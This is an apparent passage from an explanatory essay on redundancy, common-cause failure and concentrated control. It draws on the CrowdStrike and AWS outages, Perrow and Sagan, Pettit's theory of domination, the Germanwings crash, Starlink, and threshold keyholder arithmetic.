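It's less clear that a second program would have prevented the failure. NERL's specification had asked for software that could cope with duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer found the coding more complex than expected and left out the necessary logic. Another team might have included it, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that a team is more likely than average to fail on a part of the task that another team found difficult. NERL said the main obstacle was the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second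 program. It uses diverse software for radar and for radio communication with aircraft, but neither it nor the manufacturer knew of an air traffic service that used it for flight plans.

More cheaply, the designers could have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary. The manufacturer agreed, in hindsight, that they should have done this. NERL defended stopping the system because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The software had also handled more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination of circumstances. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel asked NERL to review its policy and explain, with evidence, which systems have diverse software and which do not, but did not tell it to write a second program.

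### Monoculture

NERL owned both of its computers and could have made them different. When thousands of organisations independently buy the same product, nobody can make that choice for all of them. The result is a monoculture, in which many parties use one design and share its flaws.

Daniel Geer and six other security specialists applied this idea to Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Weeks earlier, the Blaster worm had spread through computers running Windows. Geer and colleagues argued that since most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating system, one flaw could expose nearly all of them to the same attack. They also argued that Microsoft made its products hard to leave by tying them closely together, and that the added complexity led to more flaws. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.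 The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the paper, had a commercial interest in its conclusion because its members included competitors of Microsoft, though that doesn't make the argument about shared flaws wrong.

To see what monoculture changes and what it doesn't, suppose each of 100 hospitals depends on one security product, and any product has a 1% chance in a year of a flaw that shuts down all its users for a day.

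| | All 100 use one product | Ten products, ten hospitals each |
|---|---|---|
| A given hospital's chance of a shutdown | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of shutdowns per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital shuts down | 1% | About 9.6% |
| Chance that all 100 shut down in the same year | 1% | About 1 in 10²⁰, if flaws are independent |

Monoculture therefore leaves each hospital's own risk unchanged and makes shutdowns rarer, but it does harm by making them larger. If ten hospitals close, they can send their patients to the other ninety, but if all hundred close, the patients have nowhere to go. Each buyer sees only its own 1% and has good reasons to choose the market leader, such as price, trained staff and quick fixes for flaws. The danger is shared, which helps explain why ordinary purchasing does little to reduce it.

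However, an attacker who needs to break into only one hospital benefits from diversity, because ten products give them ten chances to find a flaw. As with the tank's second valve, whether diversity reduces the risk depends on which failure is the top event.

The largest test of the argument so far came early on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the file relied on 21 input values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have accessed. Because Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows, which often crashed again on restarting. The mismatch had been in the software since February, but earlier files had not used the 21st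 value.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had reached about 8.5 million computers by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Hospitals postponed operations and banks lost services. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft.

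The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of those running Windows, so limiting Windows to half of all machines would probably have made little difference. CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that others depended on, and market share among all computers is a poor measure of that dependence.

The timing of the release mattered as much as the shared product. CrowdStrike sent such files to all its customers at once, including those that had chosen to run older versions of Falcon itself as a precaution. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped there. Afterwards it introduced staged releases. These provide some of the benefits of diversity, because computers running the same product briefly have different files. However, the last machines to receive a file are protected later, which matters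 when the file describes an attack already under way.

### Perrow, his critics and Sagan

In all these cases the shared cause was fairly simple once found. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more concerned about accidents in which small, unrelated faults combine. His leading example in *Normal Accidents* (1984) was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. A relief valve on the reactor then opened and stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. None of these faults would normally have destroyed a reactor by itself.

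Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes, so people have no time to work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow placed nuclear plants high on both scales and argued that some serious accidents there are inevitable, or "normal", even if they are rare.

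He also thought that no organisation could be well suited to both complexity and tight coupling. Complexity calls for local staff who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling calls for strict central control so that everyone responds quickly and in the same way. Adding a safety device also creates a difficulty, because it is one more part that can interact with the others.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations seemed to manage this combination rather well. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric. On a carrier, a strict hierarchy handles routine work, but when the pace rises, whoever knows the task best makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, watch each other's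 work and report mistakes without expecting punishment. This research became known as high-reliability theory and challenges Perrow's claim that an organisation must choose between central and local authority.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the record of American nuclear weapons. He initially expected high-reliability theory to do better, since no accidental nuclear detonation or war had occurred, but he found more close calls in the archives than he had anticipated. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there to watch an early-warning radar station, so that commanders would have a second source of information if the station went silent. This backup could itself have caused a false alarm, because if the bomber had hit the station and a bomb had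 detonated, the result could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

Sagan later set out three ways in which redundancy can backfire. Backup units may interact or share a cause of failure, people may work less carefully because they expect someone else to catch a mistake, and managers may use the extra safety to run the system harder. The second effect can outweigh the benefit of an extra check. If one careful inspector misses 10% of faults, two who are equally careful and work independently miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, more than one careful inspector would. In this example, redundancy still helps as long as each inspector misses less than about 32%.

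The dispute is hard to settle with cases. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a long quiet period doesn't refute it. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, which could be partly due to luck. Sagan's close calls can be read either way, because the system repeatedly came near disaster and something stopped it each time. His narrower claim, that a redundant part can cause a failure, is easier to check.

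### The AWS outage of October 2025

Many organisations that would once have run their own servers now rent them from a few companies. Doug Jacobson, a computer engineer, argues in IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet* that this has turned local failures into widespread ones. He calls the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other, a single point of failure. If a name has no address, a service can be unreachable even when it is running perfectly.

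This happened to Amazon Web Services (AWS) late on 19 October 2025. The fault began in DynamoDB, a database on which many of AWS's other services in Northern Virginia depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the DNS Planner regularly produces plans that match DynamoDB's name to a set of working machines. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS runs the copies independently in three separate groups of data centres, so that the loss of one or two will not stop updates. That night two of them interfered with each other:

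1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began applying it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor picked up one of these and applied it quickly.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date, so nothing stopped it.
4. The fast Enactor started a routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. The old plan now in force was among them.

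Deleting that plan removed every numerical address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the records in a state that none of the three Enactors could repair, so engineers had to restore them by hand, which took until 2:25 the next morning. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition because the outcome depends on which process acts first.

The sequence closely supports Sagan's claim. The failure required redundancy, because a single Enactor would have applied its plans one after another, with no faster copy to overtake it. Going back to a single Enactor would still be a poor remedy, because losing it would stop all updates. The three copies also shared one set of records, so each could damage what the others relied on, which made them less independent than their separate locations suggested.

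Most of the disruption came after engineers repaired the DNS record. The table shows how the failure spread, with times (Pacific) reported by AWS.

| Service | What went wrong | When it recovered on 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Its name had no address | 2:40 a.m. |
| EC2, which rents out servers | Could not start new servers, then fell behind in connecting them to the network | 1:50 p.m. |
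| Network load balancers, which share traffic among servers | Health checks failed on servers that were not yet connected, and automatic failover removed working capacity | 2:09 p.m. |
| Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | Lost internal servers after the failed health checks and could not easily replace them | 2:15 p.m. |

EC2 keeps a "lease" on each physical server, which it must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases ran out. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting the machines that managed the leases, which cleared the backlog.

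The load balancers failed in a different way. Their health checks alternately rejected and accepted new servers that were working but had not yet received their network settings. This extra activity slowed the checking system and triggered an automatic protection that took more capacity out of service. The errors stopped after engineers switched off that protection at 9:36 a.m.

Both of Perrow's properties appear here. Leases that expire within minutes are an example of tight coupling, and the interactive complexity lies in a combination nobody had planned for, of a lease backlog, late network settings and health checks. But engineers improvised under pressure, which the Berkeley researchers would regard as a strength. Little went wrong where the coupling was loose. Servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still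 use those copies.

AWS's repairs mostly give the system more room to absorb faults. AWS switched off the automatic DNS process worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long. These changes should make a repeat less likely, though other services still depend on DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier, September 2015 failure in the same part of the United States that also spread to services that relied on the database.

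The outage also took down the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Mir (2026), in *Outage Chaos*, blames such episodes on reliance on a few cloud companies and calls for antitrust enforcement and rules that would let services work together. Having more providers would limit how many customers one failure affects, as in the example of the hospitals, but it would not have prevented the race between the Enactors, which took place inside one company's service.

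### Random failure and targeted attack in networks

Physicists have studied how failures affect a network by looking only at its pattern of links. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási compared random networks, where most nodes have about the same number of links, with scale-free networks, where most nodes have very few links and a handful of hubs have a great many. They simulated a network of each kind with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, removed nodes, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

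Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the scale-free network hardly changed the average distance between nodes, because a random choice nearly always falls on a node with few links, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the random network, the choice of nodes made little difference. Removing about 18% of the nodes, largest hubs first, broke the scale-free network into small pieces, while the random network held together until about 28%.

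They then applied the method to a map of the internet with about 6,200 nodes, each representing the network of a whole organisation, such as an internet provider. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no noticeable effect on the average distance, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. The map broke into disconnected pieces after losing roughly the best-connected 3% of its nodes. Many readers concluded that an attacker could bring down the internet by destroying a few hubs.

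John Doyle and colleagues disputed this in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005). A router, the machine that passes traffic along, has limited total capacity, so it can have many slow links or a few very fast ones. Engineers therefore put routers with many links at the edge of the network, where they gather traffic from homes and offices. They build the core from fast routers with few links each and alternative paths between them. Destroying the router with the most links would cut off its local customers but leave the rest of the network working.

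To support the point, they constructed networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but were joined differently. A version with hubs at the centre was fragile and carried little traffic. One built on engineering principles carried far more and survived the loss of its best-connected nodes. Counting the links per node therefore cannot show whether a network has a vulnerable centre.

The two papers partly describe different things, since a node was an organisation's network in the earlier paper and a single machine in the later one. This difference weakens the practical conclusion that people drew from the earlier paper. Its simulation removes a large provider's whole network in one step, which an attacker cannot do, and a router that an attacker could destroy is probably not a hub on which the internet depends. The earlier result still holds for abstract scale-free networks.

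Doyle and colleagues traced the internet's real fragility to the protocols its machines share. These protocols can route traffic around a broken router, but they generally accept information without verifying it, so a false or faulty message can spread through equipment that is working correctly. The AWS outage fits this account better than one based on the loss of a hub. DynamoDB's machines were still there, but other computers could not find them because one DNS record was empty.

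## Centralised control and concentrated power

An accidentally emptied record made DynamoDB unreachable, but AWS can also cut off a customer deliberately. In January 2021, it stopped hosting the social network Parler because it judged that Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. The site went offline for about a month. More reliable software would not have changed AWS's power to cut Parler off.

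Control over a system is the ability to make it act, to stop it, or to set its rules. Different groups can hold these abilities. A winning coalition is a group that can make the system act whatever the others do, and a blocking coalition is a group that can prevent it from acting. The UN Security Council adopts a resolution on peace and security if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members votes against it. Any nine members that include all five permanent ones are therefore a winning coalition. Each permanent member is a blocking coalition by itself, and so are any seven members who withhold their votes. Changing these rules means amending the UN Charter, which requires the agreement of two thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent Council members.

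The United States can block a UN Security Council resolution alone but needs at least eight other governments to pass one. Control in the council is therefore centralised only for blocking resolutions.

### What control is not

Dependence gives a supplier control only if the supplier is free to refuse, though people often infer control from dependence alone. Heathrow depended on the North Hyde substation, but National Grid could not tell the airport which flights to run and had no right to withhold power from a customer it disliked.

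A person can also control a company without owning most of it. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a fifth of Meta's shares, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

A large market share shows that many customers buy from a company, but not whether they could buy elsewhere. A firm might sell 80% of a country's pencils and still have no power over its customers if they could easily buy pencils from another company.

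Technical centralisation concerns where the equipment is, and control concerns who decides what it does. Secure devices at just two American sites hold the master key used to authenticate the internet's top-level DNS records, but staff can use it only when at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site take part. AWS, by contrast, has data centres around the world, but one company controls them all.

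### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a market of a hundred equal firms. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

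The Banzhaf index measures voting power by how often a member's vote decides the result. For each member, the analyst counts the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left, then divides by the total of these counts for all members. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used this reasoning in 1965 to criticise the county board of Nassau, New York. Its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, but one of them with all three smaller members had at most 56 votes. The member for North Hempstead, with 21 votes, could therefore never affect the result. On the Security Council, where every member has one vote, a permanent member's vote decides the result about ten times as often as an elected member's, if abstentions count as votes against.

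In 2017, Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of parties who together could take over a blockchain network. They calculated it separately for each part of the network that an attacker might capture. At the time, five groups of miners had more than half of Bitcoin's mining power, but most of the computers on its network ran the same program, so the coefficient for software was 1.

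These measures can give different results for the same organisation. Suppose three banks run a payment network. Each has votes in proportion to its share of the payments, and a motion passes with more than half of the votes.

| Shares of payments and of votes | HHI | Banzhaf index | Fewest banks that can pass a motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 4,806 | One third each | 2 |
| 51%, 25%, 24% | 3,802 | 1, 0 and 0 | 1 |

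The first network is more concentrated by the HHI. But any two banks there make a majority, so no bank can act alone and the smallest has as much voting power as the largest. In the second network, one bank decides everything, and the other two have no say even though together they handle nearly half the payments.

A bank's power depends on the voting rule as well as the shares. If the first network required two thirds of the votes, no motion could pass without both large banks, and the small bank's index would fall from one third to zero without anyone's share changing. Passing a motion would still take two banks, but either large bank could block it alone. Many blockchains have a similar rule, so a published Nakamoto coefficient may be the smallest number of parties who could halt the network or the smallest number who could direct it, and these can differ.

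All three measures require a list of separate parties, and that list may be wrong. Anyone who measured trading on QuadrigaCX by account would have counted Gerald Cotten's aliases as independent traders. The Banzhaf index also treats every coalition as equally likely, although allies tend to vote together. None of the measures accounts for a court or regulator that could overrule the parties, so they cannot show whether anyone's power is unchecked.

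### Power that nobody misuses

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that people subject to someone's unchecked power have a complaint even if that person never does anything they object to. He takes the idea from ancient Rome, where a slave was unfree even if the master, or *dominus*, let him do as he liked.

Pettit defines domination in terms of interference. An agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a choice if they have the power to interfere with it more or less at will. An agent dominates a person if this power extends to that person's basic liberties, the choices that matter for a good life in their society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. The agent may be a person or an organisation,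 such as a company or government.

His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but who lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker speaks freely in the ordinary sense, but only because the employer permits it.

Pettit thinks people have enough protection, even if it is incomplete, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. This gives at least a rough test of whether a check is effective. The law usually has to provide this protection, but social norms or the prospect of ostracism may sometimes be enough.

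On this view, concentrated power can be a failure when no bad event occurs. If part of a system's purpose is to let people live without depending on someone else's goodwill, it fails as soon as one party gains unchecked power over them, even if it delivers every service on time.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the idea that unused power makes people less free. According to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, they hold that a person's freedom depends partly on the probability of future interference. On their account, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master may change his mind and the slave has to keep him happy in the meantime. Kramer gives the example of a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule his neighbours but hates the idea and goes to live in a cave. Kramer sees no loss of freedom if there is no chance that the giant will interfere.

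Pettit replies that a powerful agent's neighbours have two separate reasons for concern. One is that the agent might interfere with them, and this concern shrinks as interference becomes less likely. The other is that the agent has power over them now, and this concern remains however unlikely the agent is to use it.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that Pettit's account makes domination inescapable, because any group of strangers could band together against you and so, by Pettit's standard, would seem to dominate you already. Pettit answers with a related distinction between a group that might form and an agent that already exists and has the power to interfere. He says that hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer only if each customer knows that the others would back him up.

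That seems a good answer to Kolodny, but it answers Kramer less well. The giant exists and knows his own strength, so Pettit has to say that the giant dominates his neighbours, which many people will find hard to believe. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's response to Kramer and Carter also leaves him with a dilemma. He could escape it by conceding that domination does not limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their own best interests.

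In practice, the two views often lead to the same checks. People in power change their minds, fall ill or hand over to successors, and those under them can rarely judge accurately how likely interference is.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit so that one can take over if the other is incapacitated. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes how this arrangement failed on a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015. Half an hour into the flight, the captain left the cockpit. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot had set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting. The aircraft descended from 38,000 feet and hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board.

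The civil control centre at Marseille called the aircraft eleven times during the descent. Outside the cockpit, someone sounded the buzzer, called on the interphone, knocked and finally struck the door violently. The co-pilot did not answer, and nobody could break in. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required cockpit doors to withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and attempts to force them. The lock on this one worked as follows:

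- Someone outside could enter the normal code, which sounded a buzzer for one second. The pilot then decided whether to unlock the door.
- If the pilots might have collapsed, the person outside could enter an emergency code. The buzzer sounded for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit responded, the door unlocked for five seconds.
- A pilot who moved a switch to LOCK overrode either request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could then do the same again.

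An airline could choose the settings for each aircraft, but in flight the pilot at the switch had final control of the lock. The emergency code was for reaching a pilot who had stopped functioning, and the LOCK position was for keeping out a hijacker who had obtained the code. Neither protected against a conscious pilot who wanted to keep the captain out, so the strengthened door gave the co-pilot sole control of the aircraft.

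The designers could not easily have fixed this by letting the crew open the door from outside because, in the BEA's words, "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight became incoherent, left the cockpit and then tried to use his code to get back in. The first officer had brought an off-duty captain into the cockpit to help, and passengers held the sick captain down until the plane landed. If the sick captain had been able to override the lock, he might have returned to the controls.

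Nobody who could have grounded the Germanwings co-pilot knew how dangerous he had become. His instructors had rated him above standard, and none of the interviewed pilots who had flown with him in the months before the crash reported any concern. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the aviation authorities. On the outbound flight that morning, the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit, but French controllers' screens did not show that setting.

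The BEA found twelve accidents and incidents since 1980 in which a crew member had deliberately endangered an aircraft, might have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected the flight. In one, sixteen months before the Germanwings crash, the autopilot was set to descend to the ground while a captain of the Mozambican airline LAM was alone in the cockpit and others knocked on the door. The BEA still considered hijacking the greater threat. It examined fingerprint readers, a key that the departing pilot would carry, and a secure area large enough to include the lavatory. It decided not to recommend a new door design because each option reduced security or added cost for little benefit. Its main recommendations were better medical follow-up and more support for pilots who fear losing their licences.

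That decision was based on weighing probabilities, as Carter and Kramer suggest, and it is hard to fault for a door. Passengers cannot fly the aircraft, so somebody has to hold this power over them, though a check can limit it. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended keeping at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this would make a suicide harder but not impossible. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain had deliberately crashed his aircraft with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44 people. The rule also lets another person into the cockpit, and that person could be a threat. In 2016 the agency left the choice to airlines, and Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the rule the following year.

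### Starlink

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, once went down by accident. According to a report that SpaceX disputes, Musk also once had part of it switched off.

The accident happened on 24 July 2025, when Starlink users in the United States and Europe lost service for about two and a half hours. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that a website for tracking outages received as many as 61,000 reports. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, blamed the failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network". Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) reports that the satellites and other hardware were not at fault. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks, saw connections return gradually and in no clear regional pattern, as they might if the software that routes traffic were restarting. Starlink could lose many of its more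 than 7,900 satellites and keep working, but they all relied on the same core software.

Days later, Reuters (2025) described an earlier loss of service, in late September 2022, when Ukrainian forces were trying to retake territory around Kherson from Russia. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk instructed Nicolls to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals, the dishes that connect users to the satellites. Ukrainian sources said that surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. A military official blamed the blackout for the failure to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, a town that Ukraine later recaptured.

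SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk did not respond to Reuters. In March 2025, he had written about cutting off Ukraine: "We would never do such a thing." Reuters could not establish why or exactly when he gave the order, or how long the outage lasted. Its three sources thought he feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, a fear some senior US officials shared.

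There is better evidence for the outage than for Musk's order. Two named witnesses who were in southern Ukraine then described losing service, one for several hours and the other for several days, but the account of the order comes from the three unnamed people. The story is also easy to confuse with one about Crimea from the same month. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there before a Ukrainian attack. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed.

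An accidental outage and a deliberate shutdown look the same to a soldier whose screen goes blank. In 2022 the troops could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else. SpaceX could reduce the risk of another accident by making its software more robust, and a contract could limit its right to cut service, but each measure would address only one of the two risks. A second network from another company would help with both, and Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told Reuters that in wartime "you want duplicated systems". However, the nearest rival at the time, OneWeb, had only about 650 satellites, and an industry analyst saw nothing that could replace Starlink.

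Poland's position also shows how little control an owner or paying customer may have. By 2025 it had bought about 25,000 of the Starlink terminals in Ukraine, roughly half the total, and was paying their subscriptions. SpaceX could still decide where they worked, set rules for their use and stop the service, although it had no power to direct Ukraine's army. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for drone attacks because it had never intended the service for offensive purposes.

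The US government also depends on SpaceX. During a quarrel with President Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat. By Pettit's definition, the threat itself would count as interference if NASA had reason to believe it.

Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, asked Trump and other American officials to help him get Musk's permission to guide strikes inside Russia with Starlink. A wartime president needed a foreign businessman's consent, much like the worker who may speak only if the employer allows it. It is less clear whether this is domination in Pettit's strict sense, because Pettit is concerned with the basic liberties of individual people, and guiding missiles with a company's satellites is hardly one of those. Ukrainians could reply that their basic liberties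 depend on the outcome of the war. SpaceX could point out that it never promised to support such attacks, and that a company that helps to aim them is partly responsible for the results.

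## How the two failures differ, and where reducing one increases the other

SpaceX could guard against another Starlink outage by running a second, independently written version of its core software. Service would fail less often, but the company could still cut off any customer it chose. It could limit that power by agreeing not to change anyone's coverage without a second organisation's consent. But if its engineers also needed this consent to restore coverage after a fault, a delay in getting it could prolong the outage.

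### The same mathematics for components and voters

Reliability engineers and theorists of voting both study which groups are enough to make a system act and which are enough to stop it. Engineers call a set of components a path set if the system works whenever all of them work, whatever happens to the rest. In a voting body, the same set is a winning coalition. K. G. Ramamurthy connected the two theories in *Coherent Structures and Simple Games* (1990). Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, reproduce his list of equivalent terms, which includes these:

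| Reliability theory | Theory of voting |
|---|---|
| Component | Player, such as a voter |
| Minimal path set | Minimal winning coalition |
| Minimal cut set | Minimal blocking coalition |

Both theories assume that a system does nothing when no component works, that it works when all of them do, and that adding a working component never makes it fail. Real equipment can violate the last assumption. At AWS, a second working copy of the DNS Enactor helped cause the October 2025 outage.

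The water tank with two pumps, A and B, and one valve, V, has the same structure as a three-member committee that passes a motion when the chair and at least one other member agree. The chair corresponds to V. The minimal path sets are {V, A} and {V, B}, so the chair can pass a motion with either colleague but not alone. The minimal cut sets are {V} and {A, B}, so a motion can be blocked by the chair alone or by the other two members together.

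Let w be the number of members in the smallest winning coalition, and b the number in the smallest blocking coalition. Control is concentrated when w is small, because a few people can direct the system. The system is fragile when b is small, because losing a few people stops it. For a person who holds the only key, w and b are both 1. (Definitions vary slightly. *The topology of simple games* (2025) counts a coalition as blocking only if it cannot also win, which would exclude this person.)

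For any system with n members,

w + b ≤ n + 1

This is because any group of w − 1 members is too small to act alone, so the other n − w + 1 members can block the system by staying away. The smallest blocking coalition therefore has at most n − w + 1 members.

In a committee of five that needs three votes, w and b are both 3, so their sum reaches the limit of 6. Requiring four votes would make it harder for a few members to take over, but any two absences would then stop the committee. In the committee with the powerful chair, w is 2 and b is 1, so their sum is below the limit of 4. If it switched to a simple majority, b would rise to 2 and w would stay the same. So reducing one failure has to increase the other only when the sum is already at the limit, and adding members raises the limit.

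### Five keyholders

Suppose five people each hold a key, and any k of them can open a vault. Misusing the vault takes k corrupt keyholders, and paralysing it takes 5 − k + 1 absent ones. Each keyholder is absent on 10% of the occasions when someone needs the vault, and has a 2% chance of being corrupt. If all of this happens independently, the chance that at least three are absent is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

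The same method gives the other figures.

| Rule | Chance of paralysis | Chance that enough keyholders are corrupt to misuse the vault |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 2% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.046% | 0.38% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.0078% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 8 in 10 million |
| All 5 | 41% | 3 in a billion |

Giving four colleagues a copy of the only key nearly removes the risk of paralysis but makes misuse almost five times as likely. Requiring all five keys nearly removes the risk of misuse but makes paralysis four times as likely as with one keyholder. Requiring two, three or four of the five keys makes both failures less likely than with one keyholder. With three, paralysis is about 12 times less likely and misuse about 260 times less likely.

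The best threshold depends on how harmful each failure would be. Requiring three keys instead of two raises the risk of paralysis by 0.81 percentage points and lowers the risk of misuse by 0.38 points, so it is worthwhile if misuse would do more than about twice as much harm as paralysis. Requiring four keys instead of three is worthwhile only if misuse would do at least about 950 times as much harm. Three is the best threshold between those two ratios.

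Low thresholds can also allow two separate groups to give opposite orders. *The topology of simple games* gives an example with four players in which two pairs with no member in common can each win. This cannot happen under a threshold rule if k is more than half of n, because any two groups large enough to act then share a member.

The procedure of Poland–Lithuania's parliament was close to the rule requiring all the keys. From 1652, single deputies used the *liberum veto* to end a session and cancel everything it had passed. No small faction could legislate, but a foreign power that wanted to stop a reform had to bribe only one deputy. A blocking coalition can therefore form through corruption as well as absence. If corrupt keyholders may also withhold their keys, each key is unavailable 12% of the time instead of 10%, and the three-of-five rule fails 1.4% of the time instead of 0.86%.

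All these figures assume independence. Suppose instead that a tenth of each person's absences come from events that keep all five away, such as an epidemic, and that a tenth of the corruption comes from a cause they share, such as an employer who can threaten to dismiss them all. These are common-cause failures, and they change the results as follows:

- With three of five, the chance of paralysis rises from 0.86% to about 1.6%, and the chance of misuse rises from 0.0078% to about 0.21%.
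- With one of five, the chance of paralysis rises from 0.001% to about 1%.
- With all five, the chance of misuse rises from three in a billion to about 0.2%.

Adding more keyholders of the same kind cannot bring paralysis below 1% or misuse below 0.2%. If one person appoints all five keyholders and can dismiss them, they may give little more protection than that person's own honesty.

Keyholders' absences mostly coincide by bad luck, but a corrupt keyholder can look for accomplices, starting with whoever seems easiest to bribe or frighten. Each person approached also has a chance to report it. A threshold therefore works best when the keyholders have different employers and a safe way to report attempts to recruit them.

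### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Computer scientists make a similar distinction between two kinds of fault. A machine with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different information to different parts of the system. People who thought QuadrigaCX had merely lost its keys were in effect looking for a crash fault, but the balances Gerald Cotten invented were much closer to a Byzantine one.

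The name "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends the others, his lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, including the commander, may be traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

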